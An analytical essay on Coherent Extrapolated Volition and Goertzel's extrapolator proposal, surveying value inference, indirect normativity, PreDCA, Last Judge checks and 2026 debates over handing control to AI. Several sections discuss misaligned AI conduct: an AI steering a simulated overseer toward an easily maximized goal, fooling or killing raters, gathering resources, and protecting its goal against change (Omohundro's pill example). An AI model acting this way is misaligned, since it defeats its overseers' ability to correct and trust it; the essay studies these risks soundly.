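They describe a person as a pair. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's behavior, π:

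p(R) = π

We can observe π, but we have to infer both p and R. Suppose that Fred eats cake every evening and says every morning that he regrets it. Here are four explanations:

| What Fred wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To be healthy | He gives in to temptation in the evening |
| To be unhealthy | He always plans as if he wanted the opposite |
| To do exactly what he does | He picks whatever he wants most at that moment |
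| Nothing at all | He acts this way regardless of what he wants |

All four predict the same cake and the same regret. Asking Fred doesn't help because his answers are also behavior. The explanation that he wants to be unhealthy always works because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged. If −p is a planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

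An AI that accepted this explanation would predict Fred perfectly and try to make him ill.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that choosing the simplest doesn't help here. Reversing the goal and planner adds very little to the program. The explanation in which Fred wants nothing is little longer than a description of his behavior, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description, because every explanation has to produce the same behavior. The sensible explanation also has to identify which of Fred's actions are mistakes, so it is probably longer.

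This result depends somewhat on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the single character "0", but the inventor would already need to know that explanation. They add that without any assumptions about how people plan, an AI can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

Their remedy is to add "normative assumptions", which can't come from observation alone. One might be that regret usually indicates a mistake. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is acting irrationally. So the result doesn't rule out an extrapolator, but its builder has to supply these assumptions somehow.

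Today's language models have probably learned many of people's shared judgments from human writing. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues recall in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that AI safety researchers once worried about how a cleaning robot would tell trash from belongings. A language model can already predict that a candy wrapper is less likely than a cellphone to belong to someone, and it would probably explain Fred's cake much as his friends would. This is the best argument for Goertzel's claim, because an AI's makers don't have to write down what it has already learned. But people's shared judgments mostly concern ordinary cases, and no human writing shows what somebody would want after a thousand years of thought.

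Yudkowsky's extrapolator might also have a complete readout of Fred's brain. Seeing how he reaches his decisions would rule out some explanations, but the builder would still need a rule for telling wants from mistakes. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest modeling people as making good use of limited mental resources, so that many biases are reasonable shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version of this idea, in which biases made sense in the environment where humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult in practice, and it assumes that people's goals roughly amount to reproductive success, which they don't.

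### A definition nobody has to compute

Another approach is to let a person work out what they want and define the AI's goal as whatever they conclude. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this into a precise definition. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is good instead of a description of what is good. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the basic idea like this:

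U(w) = the rating I would give to world w if I had thought about it under ideal conditions

Christiano's formalization defines both the person and the ideal conditions mathematically. It starts from detailed recordings of one person's brain. The simplest programs that reproduce those recordings then define how the person would respond to anything else. The formalization places this hypothetical person in a simple virtual environment with an extremely powerful computer. They can think for as long as they like, study any subject, or simulate other people and ask for their views. When they are ready, they write down a utility function, and that function is U.

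Nobody has to run this simulation, because the AI only has to estimate the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). Nobody could count those primes, but we can define their number in one line and estimate it closely with a standard formula. Christiano hopes an AI could do something similar with U.

Christiano's definition supports Goertzel to some extent, because it shows that people can define something like an extrapolator's answer without knowing how to compute it. Christiano thought it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

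The definition avoids the problem with Fred's cake because the hypothetical person sorts their own wants from their mistakes. But it works only if the simplest programs that fit the recordings keep behaving like that person in a very strange situation. A program could reproduce every recording and then respond to the virtual room in a way the real person never would. The person also has to stay sane and well-meaning for what might be millions of years. If they ask simulated people for help, they have to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers, just as the builder of a CEV extrapolator does.

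Christiano later raised a more basic concern, that an AI could gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. It would then have a goal it didn't understand. Since resources are useful for almost any goal, it might start gathering them long before it had any idea what U contained.

In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one commenter worried that the AI might influence the hypothetical person. The AI can't send the person a message, but the person might simulate the AI on their computer to see what it will do. The AI's choices then affect what the person sees, so it could act in a way that leads them to write a utility function that is easy to maximize. The commenter thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another participant replied that the AI has no such influence if the person ignores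 it. That may work, but the person would have to choose a goal for an AI without studying how the AI would pursue it.

### Finding the goals people already have

The mathematician and alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed looking for people's values in the programs their brains run. She calls her method PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". A precursor is an agent that existed before the AI and could have prevented people from switching it on. The AI works out which programs the physical universe was running before it started, and which of these were precursors. It then picks out the humans it should serve, infers their utility functions and tries to satisfy them.

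PreDCA considers only programs that were running before the AI started, so the AI gains nothing by changing people afterward. This addresses one of Yudkowsky's old worries, that the AI would change people. But the builder needs a theory of what it means for the universe to run a program. Kosoy uses her own mathematical framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which describes beliefs about the computations the physical world carries out.

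To infer an agent's utility function, the method favors goals that are simple and that the agent is unusually good at achieving. A simplified version of the rule is:

weight(U) = 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random program does at least as well at U)

K(U) is the number of bits in the shortest description of the goal. Suppose that the AI is observing a strong chess player:

| Possible goal | Bits to describe it | Chance that a random program does at least as well | Weight |
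|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 10 | 1 in 2^20 | 1,024 |
| Lose | 10 | Almost 1 | About 0.001 |
| Make exactly the moves she made | 200 | 1 in 2^200 | 1 |

Winning and losing are equally simple goals, but almost any program is at least as good at losing as the player is. The goal of making exactly the moves she made fits her behavior perfectly, but it takes so many bits to describe that the fit adds no weight. The rule therefore rejects two of the explanations that simplicity alone couldn't reject.

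The rule can infer an agent's values from its behavior because it assumes that agents are good at getting what they want, which is itself a normative assumption. This works well for chess but less well for Fred, who reliably gets cake but would call this a weakness. The rule might conclude that he values cake.

PreDCA also assumes that people already have approximately well-defined utility functions, whereas CEV is based on what they would want after a lot of growth. If Goertzel is right that people's final values depend on their environment, those values may not be in their brains yet. Kosoy acknowledged that terms such as "agentic" are hard to define and that her definitions come with caveats, but she thought the problem was probably tractable.

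### Are human values easier than a strawberry?

Kosoy described PreDCA in an online debate that began when Rob Bensinger of MIRI claimed, as Arbital does, that people should start with a limited task AI and attempt CEV only later. Kosoy doubted that the limited task was easier. She argued that "the utility function of a given agent" is a natural concept that probably has a fairly short mathematical description. In her view, "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is harder to specify than it looks, because the idea of "undesirable side effects" is very complex.

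Yudkowsky replied that if humans had a utility function and we knew what it was, we wouldn't need CEV. An AI would have to learn what people want in extreme situations from data about much more ordinary ones, gathered while the AI was still weak enough to be safe. Human ratings couldn't be reliable, because a powerful AI could fool or kill the raters. He thought training a dangerously intelligent AI to follow CEV would be far harder than training it to accept correction.

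Bensinger agreed that a limited task might not be strictly easier. His main concern was time, because he didn't think anyone could have CEV running within a few months or years of learning how to build a superhuman AI, and he expected somebody else to build a dangerous AI if it took longer. He also thought that getting CEV 95% right could lead to enormous suffering, whereas a 95% correct strawberry AI was less likely to. Kosoy hoped that researchers would work out most of the theory before anyone could build such an AI. She admitted that the theory might be hard to apply to deep learning, because nobody understands well enough what those systems are doing.

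John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that a limited AI would also need to know a lot about human values. To have a low impact, for example, it has to know which changes to the world people care about. He added that "95% right" could mean two things. If an estimate of human values is off by 5% everywhere, acting on it gets people within 5% of the best outcome. But if it is right about 95% of possible futures and wildly wrong about the rest, a maximizer may choose a bad future whose estimated value is too high.

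To avoid relying on values, Bensinger suggested limiting what the AI thinks about, perhaps to a few cubic feet of space or to structures smaller than 10 micrometers. Wentworth objected that an AI can damage things it never thinks about. If it builds tiny machines inside a one-meter cube and ignores everything else, it may release an enormous amount of heat into its surroundings. Bensinger replied that people could keep the AI only slightly superhuman and put the cube in Antarctica or on the Moon. He acknowledged that he didn't know what research would let people control an AI's thoughts this way.

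I find Kosoy's point about the hidden complexity of side effects convincing.

Kosoy is right that "undesirable side effects" leaves a lot unspecified, and Wentworth's examples support this. But a natural definition of an agent's utility function is useful only if people have something close to a utility function, and Yudkowsky's reply casts doubt on that. Goertzel's proposal requires solving both problems, because the AI has to build the extrapolator without undesirable side effects. A finished extrapolator might help identify those side effects, but only after the dangerous part of the job was over.

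Yudkowsky makes a related argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list on MIRI's website of reasons to expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. Item 24 distinguishes two approaches to alignment and warns against confusing them. One is to build a sovereign that wants exactly what CEV describes, so that people never need to stop it. Yudkowsky thinks this can't be done on the first try, because human values are too complicated to write down or even to teach. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't share all our values but still lets people correct it. He considers this somewhat less hopeless, but compares it to taking a system that has learned arithmetic and training it to believe, as a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555.

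Other items give two reasons why teaching values is so hard. First, people who rate an AI's answers make systematic errors, so an AI that learns to predict their ratings perfectly learns the errors too. Second, training can correct an AI's false belief about the world because the belief makes its predictions fail, but training doesn't correct a wrong goal that fits all the training cases.

Goertzel's plan combines the two approaches because it needs a corrigible AI to build a machine that understands human values. But Yudkowsky's objection to CEV is mainly that it must work on the first try, in an AI that nobody can stop. A machine that only prints its answer could be wrong several times without killing anyone. Item 24 is therefore a stronger objection to Goertzel's builder than to his extrapolator.

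### Is there a shared answer to find?

Some critics think CEV is the wrong thing to specify. Leibo and colleagues object that it treats humanity's moral disagreements as if they all came from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. They discuss a story by Yudkowsky in which religious fundamentalists are about to finish the first superhuman AI. The fundamentalists imagine that an atheist is building it instead, and consider how they would persuade the atheist not to favor atheism. Eventually both sides agree not to impose their own morality through the AI.

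Leibo and colleagues doubt that real disagreements would all end this way. They borrow the political philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between a culture's "thick" morality, which includes its particular customs, and a "thin" morality that everyone might share. People often care about their customs as strongly as about the shared principles, and may not notice which are which. A morality that pleased everyone would have to be thin. They would rather study how laws, courts and social norms let people live together while still disagreeing.

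This is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky, who thought it quite unlikely that everyone would discover one grand moral theory. He also wanted the AI to fail visibly and safely if humanity's volition was too chaotic to extrapolate. But the objection is still a reason to think an extrapolator's answer could be disappointing, since it might be only that nobody wants to be turned into paperclips and that people disagree about most other things. Goertzel's version fits better with the view of Leibo and colleagues, because people would argue about the answer through their usual institutions instead of having an AI enforce it.

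Tan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right place to start. People often construct a preference when they face a choice, by weighing values that may have no common scale. Someone choosing between a career abroad and caring for a parent may have no existing preference for an extrapolator to find. Tan and colleagues propose that each AI should instead follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on these standards.

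Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, share Yudkowsky's view that an AI shouldn't simply satisfy people's current preferences. But they object that CEV is "volitional all the way down". Its only standard of correctness is what people would want, so nobody can use it without solving the whole extrapolation problem. They propose a minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values above it. People can already test much of this, for example by comparing an AI's forecasts with what happens or checking whether it expresses more confidence than it has.

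The two standards could lead to different behavior. If a CEV agent concluded that a wiser humanity would approve of some well-meant lies, it would tell those lies, whereas Kazeev and Phan's standard would forbid them whatever the extrapolation showed. Their standard can't replace an extrapolator because it doesn't address what humanity should ultimately aim for. But it might suit an AI building an extrapolator, since an honest builder would admit when it didn't know how to interpret "grown up farther together".

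### Instructing something far smarter

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer assumes that a superintelligent AI would faithfully follow our instructions. He argues that we still might not be able to instruct it sensibly, because it would have options that our concepts don't fit. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans can't imagine, so he writes fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants.

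In one memoir, the humans can help the ants only by giving them information. They can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus infects them. Goertzel's extrapolator could have the same problem, because a correct answer about what we would want if we were much wiser might make no sense to us. This is what Yudkowsky meant by a "long distance".

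Another memoir describes something close to CEV. Its narrator is a spaceship engineer working for the ants. A "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" has decided that some ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. The Council no longer tries to ask the ants about such things and instead interprets the limited evidence using competing theories. Its members disagreed about the spaceships.

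Conitzer doubts that there is always a correct answer for the Council to find. An ant that understood relativity would have to be so different from real ants that its wishes might tell us little about theirs. The Council could decide to maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would mostly be following its own view of what is good for them. Yudkowsky's caution about distant volitions would help somewhat. He wanted much stronger evidence for acting on a wish that people can't understand than for preventing something, so under his rule the Council probably wouldn't give the ants spaceships.

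The comparison with ants may exaggerate the gap. Conitzer considers whether people could understand anything a superintelligent AI understands, given enough time and help. He isn't confident that they could, and notes that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after physicists developed it. He also discusses an AI that isn't superintelligent itself but can build one that is, much like Goertzel's builder before it improves itself. Such an AI would probably know about as little as we do about how a superintelligence sees things.

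Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligent AI may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. One of these is whether there are moral facts. If there are, the AI might discover them itself, and people could leave more to its judgment. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", which computer scientists use for problems they don't expect to solve efficiently in every case. They still find good approximate solutions to many of these problems, and Conitzer thinks something similar may be possible for alignment, with a long period of reflection and help from AIs that are not yet superhuman. For Goertzel's plan, this would mean doing much of the philosophy before giving the superhuman AI its task.

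## Could people check the extrapolator before acting on its answer?

Suppose the AI finishes the volition extrapolator, and the extrapolator prints a long account of what a wiser humanity would want. Some parts please readers and others horrify them, but neither reaction is much evidence of whether the extrapolator works.

Yudkowsky thought a good future was certain to contain something that would horrify us, because things will have improved. He imagined how Americans in 1800 would react to America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, but other people would see federal law imposing a few whites' opinion about race on every state. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. If Yudkowsky is right, an answer from the extrapolator that shocked nobody would be suspicious, since it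 would mean that people today already have nearly everything right.

A broken machine may print what its readers hope for. The builder might aim for this if it counts the job as done once people are satisfied. It could also happen by accident, because people rarely look hard for a fault unless they dislike the answer. If the makers repair only the faults that lead to offensive answers, each repair makes the machine more agreeable but not necessarily more accurate.

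Some checks don't rely on anyone's reaction. The makers could ask the machine what Fred will think about eating meat after a year of studying philosophy, keep the prediction secret, and compare it with what he thinks when the year is over. A machine that often failed this test would be useless. But passing it would show only that the machine can predict a year of ordinary life, and an extrapolator has to predict changes that no living person has gone through.

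### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered letting the programmers peek at the extrapolated outcome before they irrevocably started the AI. Alternatively, they could appoint a Last Judge, an unusually tolerant and broad-minded person, who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no.

He had doubts about letting people of the past veto the future, since a judge from 1800 might have vetoed the world of 2000. But he was also uneasy about going ahead without anyone checking. He thought a finished theory of Friendly AI would settle whether the design needed a Last Judge, and he warned that setting one up safely would be difficult.

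The judge can answer only yes or no because Yudkowsky didn't want anyone to shape the result. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. The programmers may always refuse to run the AI, which leaves humanity no worse off. But adjusting a running CEV until they liked the outcome would amount to taking over the world.

One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how hard the judge's job could be. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that followed each individual's volition too literally might turn babies into a strange kind of super-infant. The judge would see the weeping parents, read the wise philosophical justifications, and have to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky didn't expect this outcome, but he admitted that he wouldn't answer ten such questions all correctly.

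Much would depend on the judge. A reader, Christian Rovner, worried that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and Yudkowsky agreed that CEV didn't rule this out. He refused to add a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. Instead, he offered the Last Judge as a safeguard, or whatever other check the theory called for.

How much a "yes" is worth depends on how the machine fails. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the extrapolator is right, and that the judge accepts a right answer only 40% of the time because right answers are often shocking. If the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability a, then:

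P(right | yes) = 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × a)

| What a broken machine prints | Chance that the judge accepts it | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious nonsense | 5% | 89% |
| Something the judge wants to hear | 90% | 31% |

The judge is a good defense against gross blunders, such as extrapolating Fred as a potted plant. But if broken machines tend to give flattering answers, people should trust the answer less after the judge says "yes" than they did before.

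Yudkowsky's more general rule was to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". He applied it to checking as well, so before anyone started the AI irrevocably, it would have to be significantly better than its programmers at verifying that such an AI works sensibly. The programmers could test this by hiding faults in trial designs and comparing how many the AI and a second team of programmers found. If the AI found 95 out of 100 and the second team found 60, that would be real evidence that the AI was better at checking. But people can only plant faults they have thought of, and these probably wouldn't include a fault in the theory of extrapolation itself.

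### Goertzel's repeated rounds

Goertzel wouldn't accept an extrapolator's answer as good even with a Last Judge, because he feared that "things are subtler than yea-or-nay". He was thinking of the case where people's extrapolated volitions settle into several different value systems. A judge who saw this could only cancel the project or let it continue, and neither choice deals with the disagreement.

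The same problem arises with a simpler answer. Suppose the machine makes ten recommendations, nine of them excellent and one atrocious. A judge who can only accept or reject the whole set has to accept the atrocious one or lose the other nine. If the judge could rule on each recommendation separately, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 possible outcomes, and the judge would have the power to steer the outcome, which Yudkowsky wanted to forbid. Goertzel's machine avoids this dilemma because it only prints a report that everybody can read, so no single person has to choose for the rest.

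He would also repeat the process until successive extrapolators' reports substantially match for a few rounds, as his stopping rule requires. Each new extrapolator would work from people as they are after studying the previous report. If the first extrapolator were perfectly correct, all the later reports should match its own.

Agreement is therefore something that correct machines would produce, but machines that share a mistake can produce it too. Imagine that the question is how much of the Earth's land a wiser humanity would leave wild. People today say 20%, and the right answer is 80%. Each machine contains a model of how people's values grow, and it cautiously splits the difference between that model's prediction and what people want now:

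answer = ½ × what people want now + ½ × what the model predicts

Suppose that people study each answer and come to accept it, so it becomes the starting point for the next round. A sound model predicts 80%. A faulty one underestimates how far people's sympathies would widen and predicts 40%, and every machine in the series inherits the fault:

| Round | Answer with the sound model | Answer with the faulty model |
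|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 78.1% | 39.4% |
| 6 | 79.1% | 39.7% |

Both series level off. If "substantially agree" means a change of less than 2 percentage points, the faulty machines meet the standard in round 4 and the sound ones only in round 5. The faulty model's prediction is closer to what people already think, so its answers don't have to move as far. More rounds don't help, because they only bring the answer closer to 40%.

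Repeating the process would reveal errors that vary at random from one machine to the next. To reveal a shared error, different teams would have to build extrapolators on different principles, preferably without seeing each other's results. In Goertzel's plan, the AI that builds the first machine might also help people interpret that machine's results.

Studying the first report could also make a second check unreliable. If the report is wrong but so persuasive that most people adopt its values, a second machine that works perfectly may still confirm it, because the machine extrapolates people who now believe the report. Yudkowsky feared that people who relied on their volitions would someday consult them and get the reply, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition."

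Goertzel's 2010 essay *Coherent Aggregated Volition* gives another reason for caution. It describes an experiment in which he gave a reasoning program some inconsistent beliefs and had it revise them one at a time to fit better with the others. The program sometimes ended up with beliefs very far from its original ones, even when a consistent set was close to them.

Suppose Fred believes that it's wrong to kill animals that can suffer, that pigs can suffer, and that killing pigs is fine. He also believes that dogs can suffer, and that pigs and dogs are alike in this respect. Giving up the belief that killing pigs is fine would make his beliefs consistent. But if the program first decides that pigs can't suffer, it then has to change what Fred believes about dogs as well. Each step removes a contradiction, but Fred ends up with false beliefs about both species instead of a better view about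 killing pigs. Goertzel said this process wasn't exactly the same as CEV, but the problem also applies to his own series of extrapolators, which could settle far from anything people would have endorsed at the start.

### A summary instead of an extrapolation

Goertzel's 2010 essay proposes an alternative that is easier to check. Coherent Aggregated Volition, or CAV, leaves out most of the extrapolation and looks for a good summary of what people already want and believe. Goertzel calls a set of goals and beliefs a "gobs". He puts the two together because what someone means by a goal depends on what they believe. The method searches for a gobs that does well on four criteria:

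- it is logically consistent
- it is compact
- it is similar, on average, to the gobses of the people in the population
- evidence supports its beliefs

*Coherent Aggregated Volition* uses "volition" in the ordinary sense of what a person chooses. Fred's volition therefore includes killing Steve and marrying Susie, and other people's wishes have to outweigh his wish to kill Steve. This makes the summary easier to check, because Fred can compare it with what he thinks now and complain if it badly misrepresents him. He couldn't do this if the summary described what he would want after studying for a thousand years.

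However, CAV leaves many choices open, and Goertzel lists averaging as one of them. Suppose that three people want to spend 10%, 10% and 70% of a budget on exploring space. The summary could be the number x that minimizes:

|x − 10|^p + |x − 10|^p + |x − 70|^p

With p = 1 the answer is 10%, and the enthusiast has no effect on it. With p = 2 it is 30%, the average. As p grows, it approaches 40%, halfway between the extremes. No fact about the three people determines which p is right. Goertzel considered this freedom an advantage, because thoughtful people could argue about the settings and produce a family of answers. He suspected that CEV would have just as many settings if anyone specified it as precisely, and that Fred's "real" wish to marry Susie might depend on one of them.

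CAV is also less ambitious than CEV, because it gives up most of what an extrapolator is for in exchange for an answer that people can check. A good summary of what Americans wanted in 1800 would have included a lot of support for slavery. The evidence criterion would count against false beliefs that people used to defend slavery, but not against indifference to the people enslaved. Goertzel acknowledged that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. He expected the summary to change as people did, so moral progress would still be up to them.

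He thought researchers could try CAV immediately on simple artificial agents, and on humanity within a few decades if it became possible to scan brains without surgery. A commenter, Tim Tyler, asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived long before such scans. That is roughly what has happened, although an AI could now assemble a crude gobs from a person's writing and interviews.

### Hibbard's objections

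A few months after Goertzel's message, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had his own proposal for safe AI, raised broader problems in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He argued that the computation would probably fail because an extrapolator predicts a range of possible futures, and there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. He found convergence hard to imagine however powerful the computer was, partly because the laws of physics aren't settled.

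Yudkowsky required the AI to stop safely if it couldn't find a coherent answer. Hibbard asked what would happen next, since one project's decision not to proceed doesn't stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by other means. A careful check therefore protects people only if everyone who could build such an AI has to pass one. Goertzel's rounds make this worse because they take time. If people needed five years to study each report, six rounds would take thirty years.

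Hibbard also criticized Yudkowsky for advising people to stay out of political fights over the design of AI. He doubted that the Singularity Institute could build a superhuman AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or published their work. He cited the case of George Davida, a Milwaukee professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, the government treated Davida this way because the device threatened its ability to break foreign codes.

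Large organizations now lead the field, as Hibbard expected, and governments care about the values of AI systems. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes a broad effort by the US federal government to dictate the values in AI models through executive orders, purchasing rules and regulatory action. A government this interested in the values of chatbots would very likely try to influence an extrapolator too.

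Hibbard also objected to computing a "final" volition in advance, since history suggests that progress has no end. This is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point that could replace itself. Hibbard proposed instead that a superintelligence keep interacting with people and learn from their happiness and unhappiness. One advantage of this over a Last Judge is that people could object every year instead of once. But the AI would still have to listen to them, and one that learns from expressions of happiness may find it easier to change the expressions than to make people happy.

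### Who may act on the answer?

Goertzel wanted the human race to study the results collectively, but he didn't explain how. Eight billion people can't all examine the machine, and somebody has to own the computers, choose the settings and see the results first. Even if the AI and its extrapolator both work perfectly, these people will be strongly tempted to abuse their position.

The owners could run the machine repeatedly with different settings and publish only the answer that suited them. Yudkowsky called a similar practice gerrymandering. If CEV failed the first time, he would allow the programmers about three tries in total, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Sixteen tries would be 4 bits, and he thought people should be extremely reluctant to go that far. Suppose each setting independently has a 10% chance of favoring the owners. The chance that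 at least one setting favors them is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, with three tries, and 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, with sixteen.

The owners could commit in advance to one setting and let outsiders repeat the calculation, but the outsiders would need the data, which may include a detailed model of everyone's mind. Goertzel also wanted an extrapolator for individuals, which would predict how a particular person would change after hearing particular arguments. It would be very effective for manipulating voters, judges and rival negotiators. Sharing the machine widely would make it harder to cheat with the settings, but would give more people a way to manipulate others.

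Yudkowsky tried to reduce the temptation by removing anything worth fighting over. He imagined Dennis, who sincerely thinks it is fair for him to own the world, and asked what advice a third party would give the programmers about Dennis. Yudkowsky would delete the third party's name from any advice before reading it, so they couldn't recommend themselves either. He hoped this would leave a rule that favors nobody, such as including everyone in the extrapolation. The argument may persuade people who already want to be fair, but it gives Dennis no reason to cooperate if he owns the data center.

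Ed Porter, a commenter on Goertzel's 2010 essay, argued that neither CEV nor CAV will have much effect unless the people who build and deploy AI decide that it's in their interest to limit their machines in this way.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. She describes the argument that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational once an AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person. Its supporters point to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the statistics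 show they are safer.

The comparison with cars fits Yudkowsky's rule about trust, because anybody can count crashes and see whether the machine drives better than they do. We can't check an answer about what a wiser humanity would want this way, so even an excellent record with cars and diseases is only indirect evidence about an AI's judgment on how society should live.

Other executives rejected a handover. Mills quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, as saying that "we should not be okay with" one, and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wants people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, who also works at OpenAI, had called the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" in the industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that people share this expectation because they think a handover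 is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. He also thought there might need to be limits on how autonomously AI is used to build the next AI systems.

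Building an extrapolator is a task, and acting on its answer would be governing, which Goertzel leaves to people. His proposal fits Amodei's distinction between the two only if people can reject the extrapolator's advice and sometimes do. If they always did what the report recommended because it came from something much wiser, the machine would govern in practice.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as doomed, except not building superintelligent AI.

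In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed slowing down instead, by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they didn't say where the limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. A strict limit might rule out Goertzel's builder, because it has to become smart enough to do a job that its makers can't.

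### Writing the answer down first

People could also write down what they want from a powerful AI and argue about the text before the AI acts on it. Anthropic already does something like this for its model Claude. In January 2026 it published a 79-page "constitution" that explains how Claude should behave and why (Abiri, 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*).

*Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for "participatory alignment", compares this document with Anthropic's 2023 version. The older one was a list of short rules from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, so Anthropic could defend its choice of sources rather than each rule. The current one, whose primary author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, relies more on broad values and good judgment. Wider participation would address the complaint that a company's staff shouldn't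 choose these values for everyone else.

A constitution for a superhuman AI would be much easier to check than an extrapolator, because people could read each clause, dispute it and compare it with what the AI does. But it would contain only what its authors already understood. Yudkowsky expected that he would get three out of ten rights wrong, and a constitution written in 1800 with the widest participation then imaginable would probably have done worse. The AI's constitution would therefore need a way to be amended, and the AI would have to accept the amendments.

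## Would an AI that outgrew its makers keep the goal they gave it?

A constitution that people can amend is of little use if the AI can rewrite it first. Goertzel worried in 2005 that once the AI was smarter than its makers, it might choose to do something other than build the extrapolator.

Suppose the makers come back after a year and find no extrapolator, only a growing number of data centers. The AI may have started with the right goal and changed it while rewriting itself. It may never have had the right goal, because its training gave it a similar one and nobody could tell the difference. Or it may have begun gathering computers to build the extrapolator, then come to value gathering them for its own sake.

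The makers would see the same data centers whether the AI's goal had drifted or it had learned the wrong goal in training, but the two problems need different remedies. Protecting the goal from change helps prevent drift, but it makes a wrongly learned goal permanent.

### A pill that changes what you want

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have certain tendencies unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. One is to protect their own utility functions.

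Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a short lecture on the paper, explains why an AI that rewrites itself would try to keep its goal. A better algorithm would improve everything the AI does afterwards, so it has a strong reason to rewrite itself. But a rewrite that slightly changed its goal would also affect everything it does afterwards, and the result could be terrible by the standard of its present goal. His example is an AI that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. An AI that understood this risk would study itself carefully before changing anything. It would also want to state its goal clearly, because its future versions will rewrite themselves too.

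Imagine that somebody offers Goertzel's builder a pill, which in practice would be a change to its code. The pill would make the AI indifferent to extrapolators and perfectly content, so that it gave every outcome a utility of 1. At present it gives a utility of 1 only to outcomes with a working extrapolator. If it declines the pill, it has a 90% chance of success. If it takes the pill, it will stop working, and there is a 5% chance that somebody else will build an extrapolator:

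decline: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

take: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

The AI declines. It knows that it would be content afterward, but contentment isn't its goal. A smarter AI would also decline, since it would only do the same calculation more accurately.

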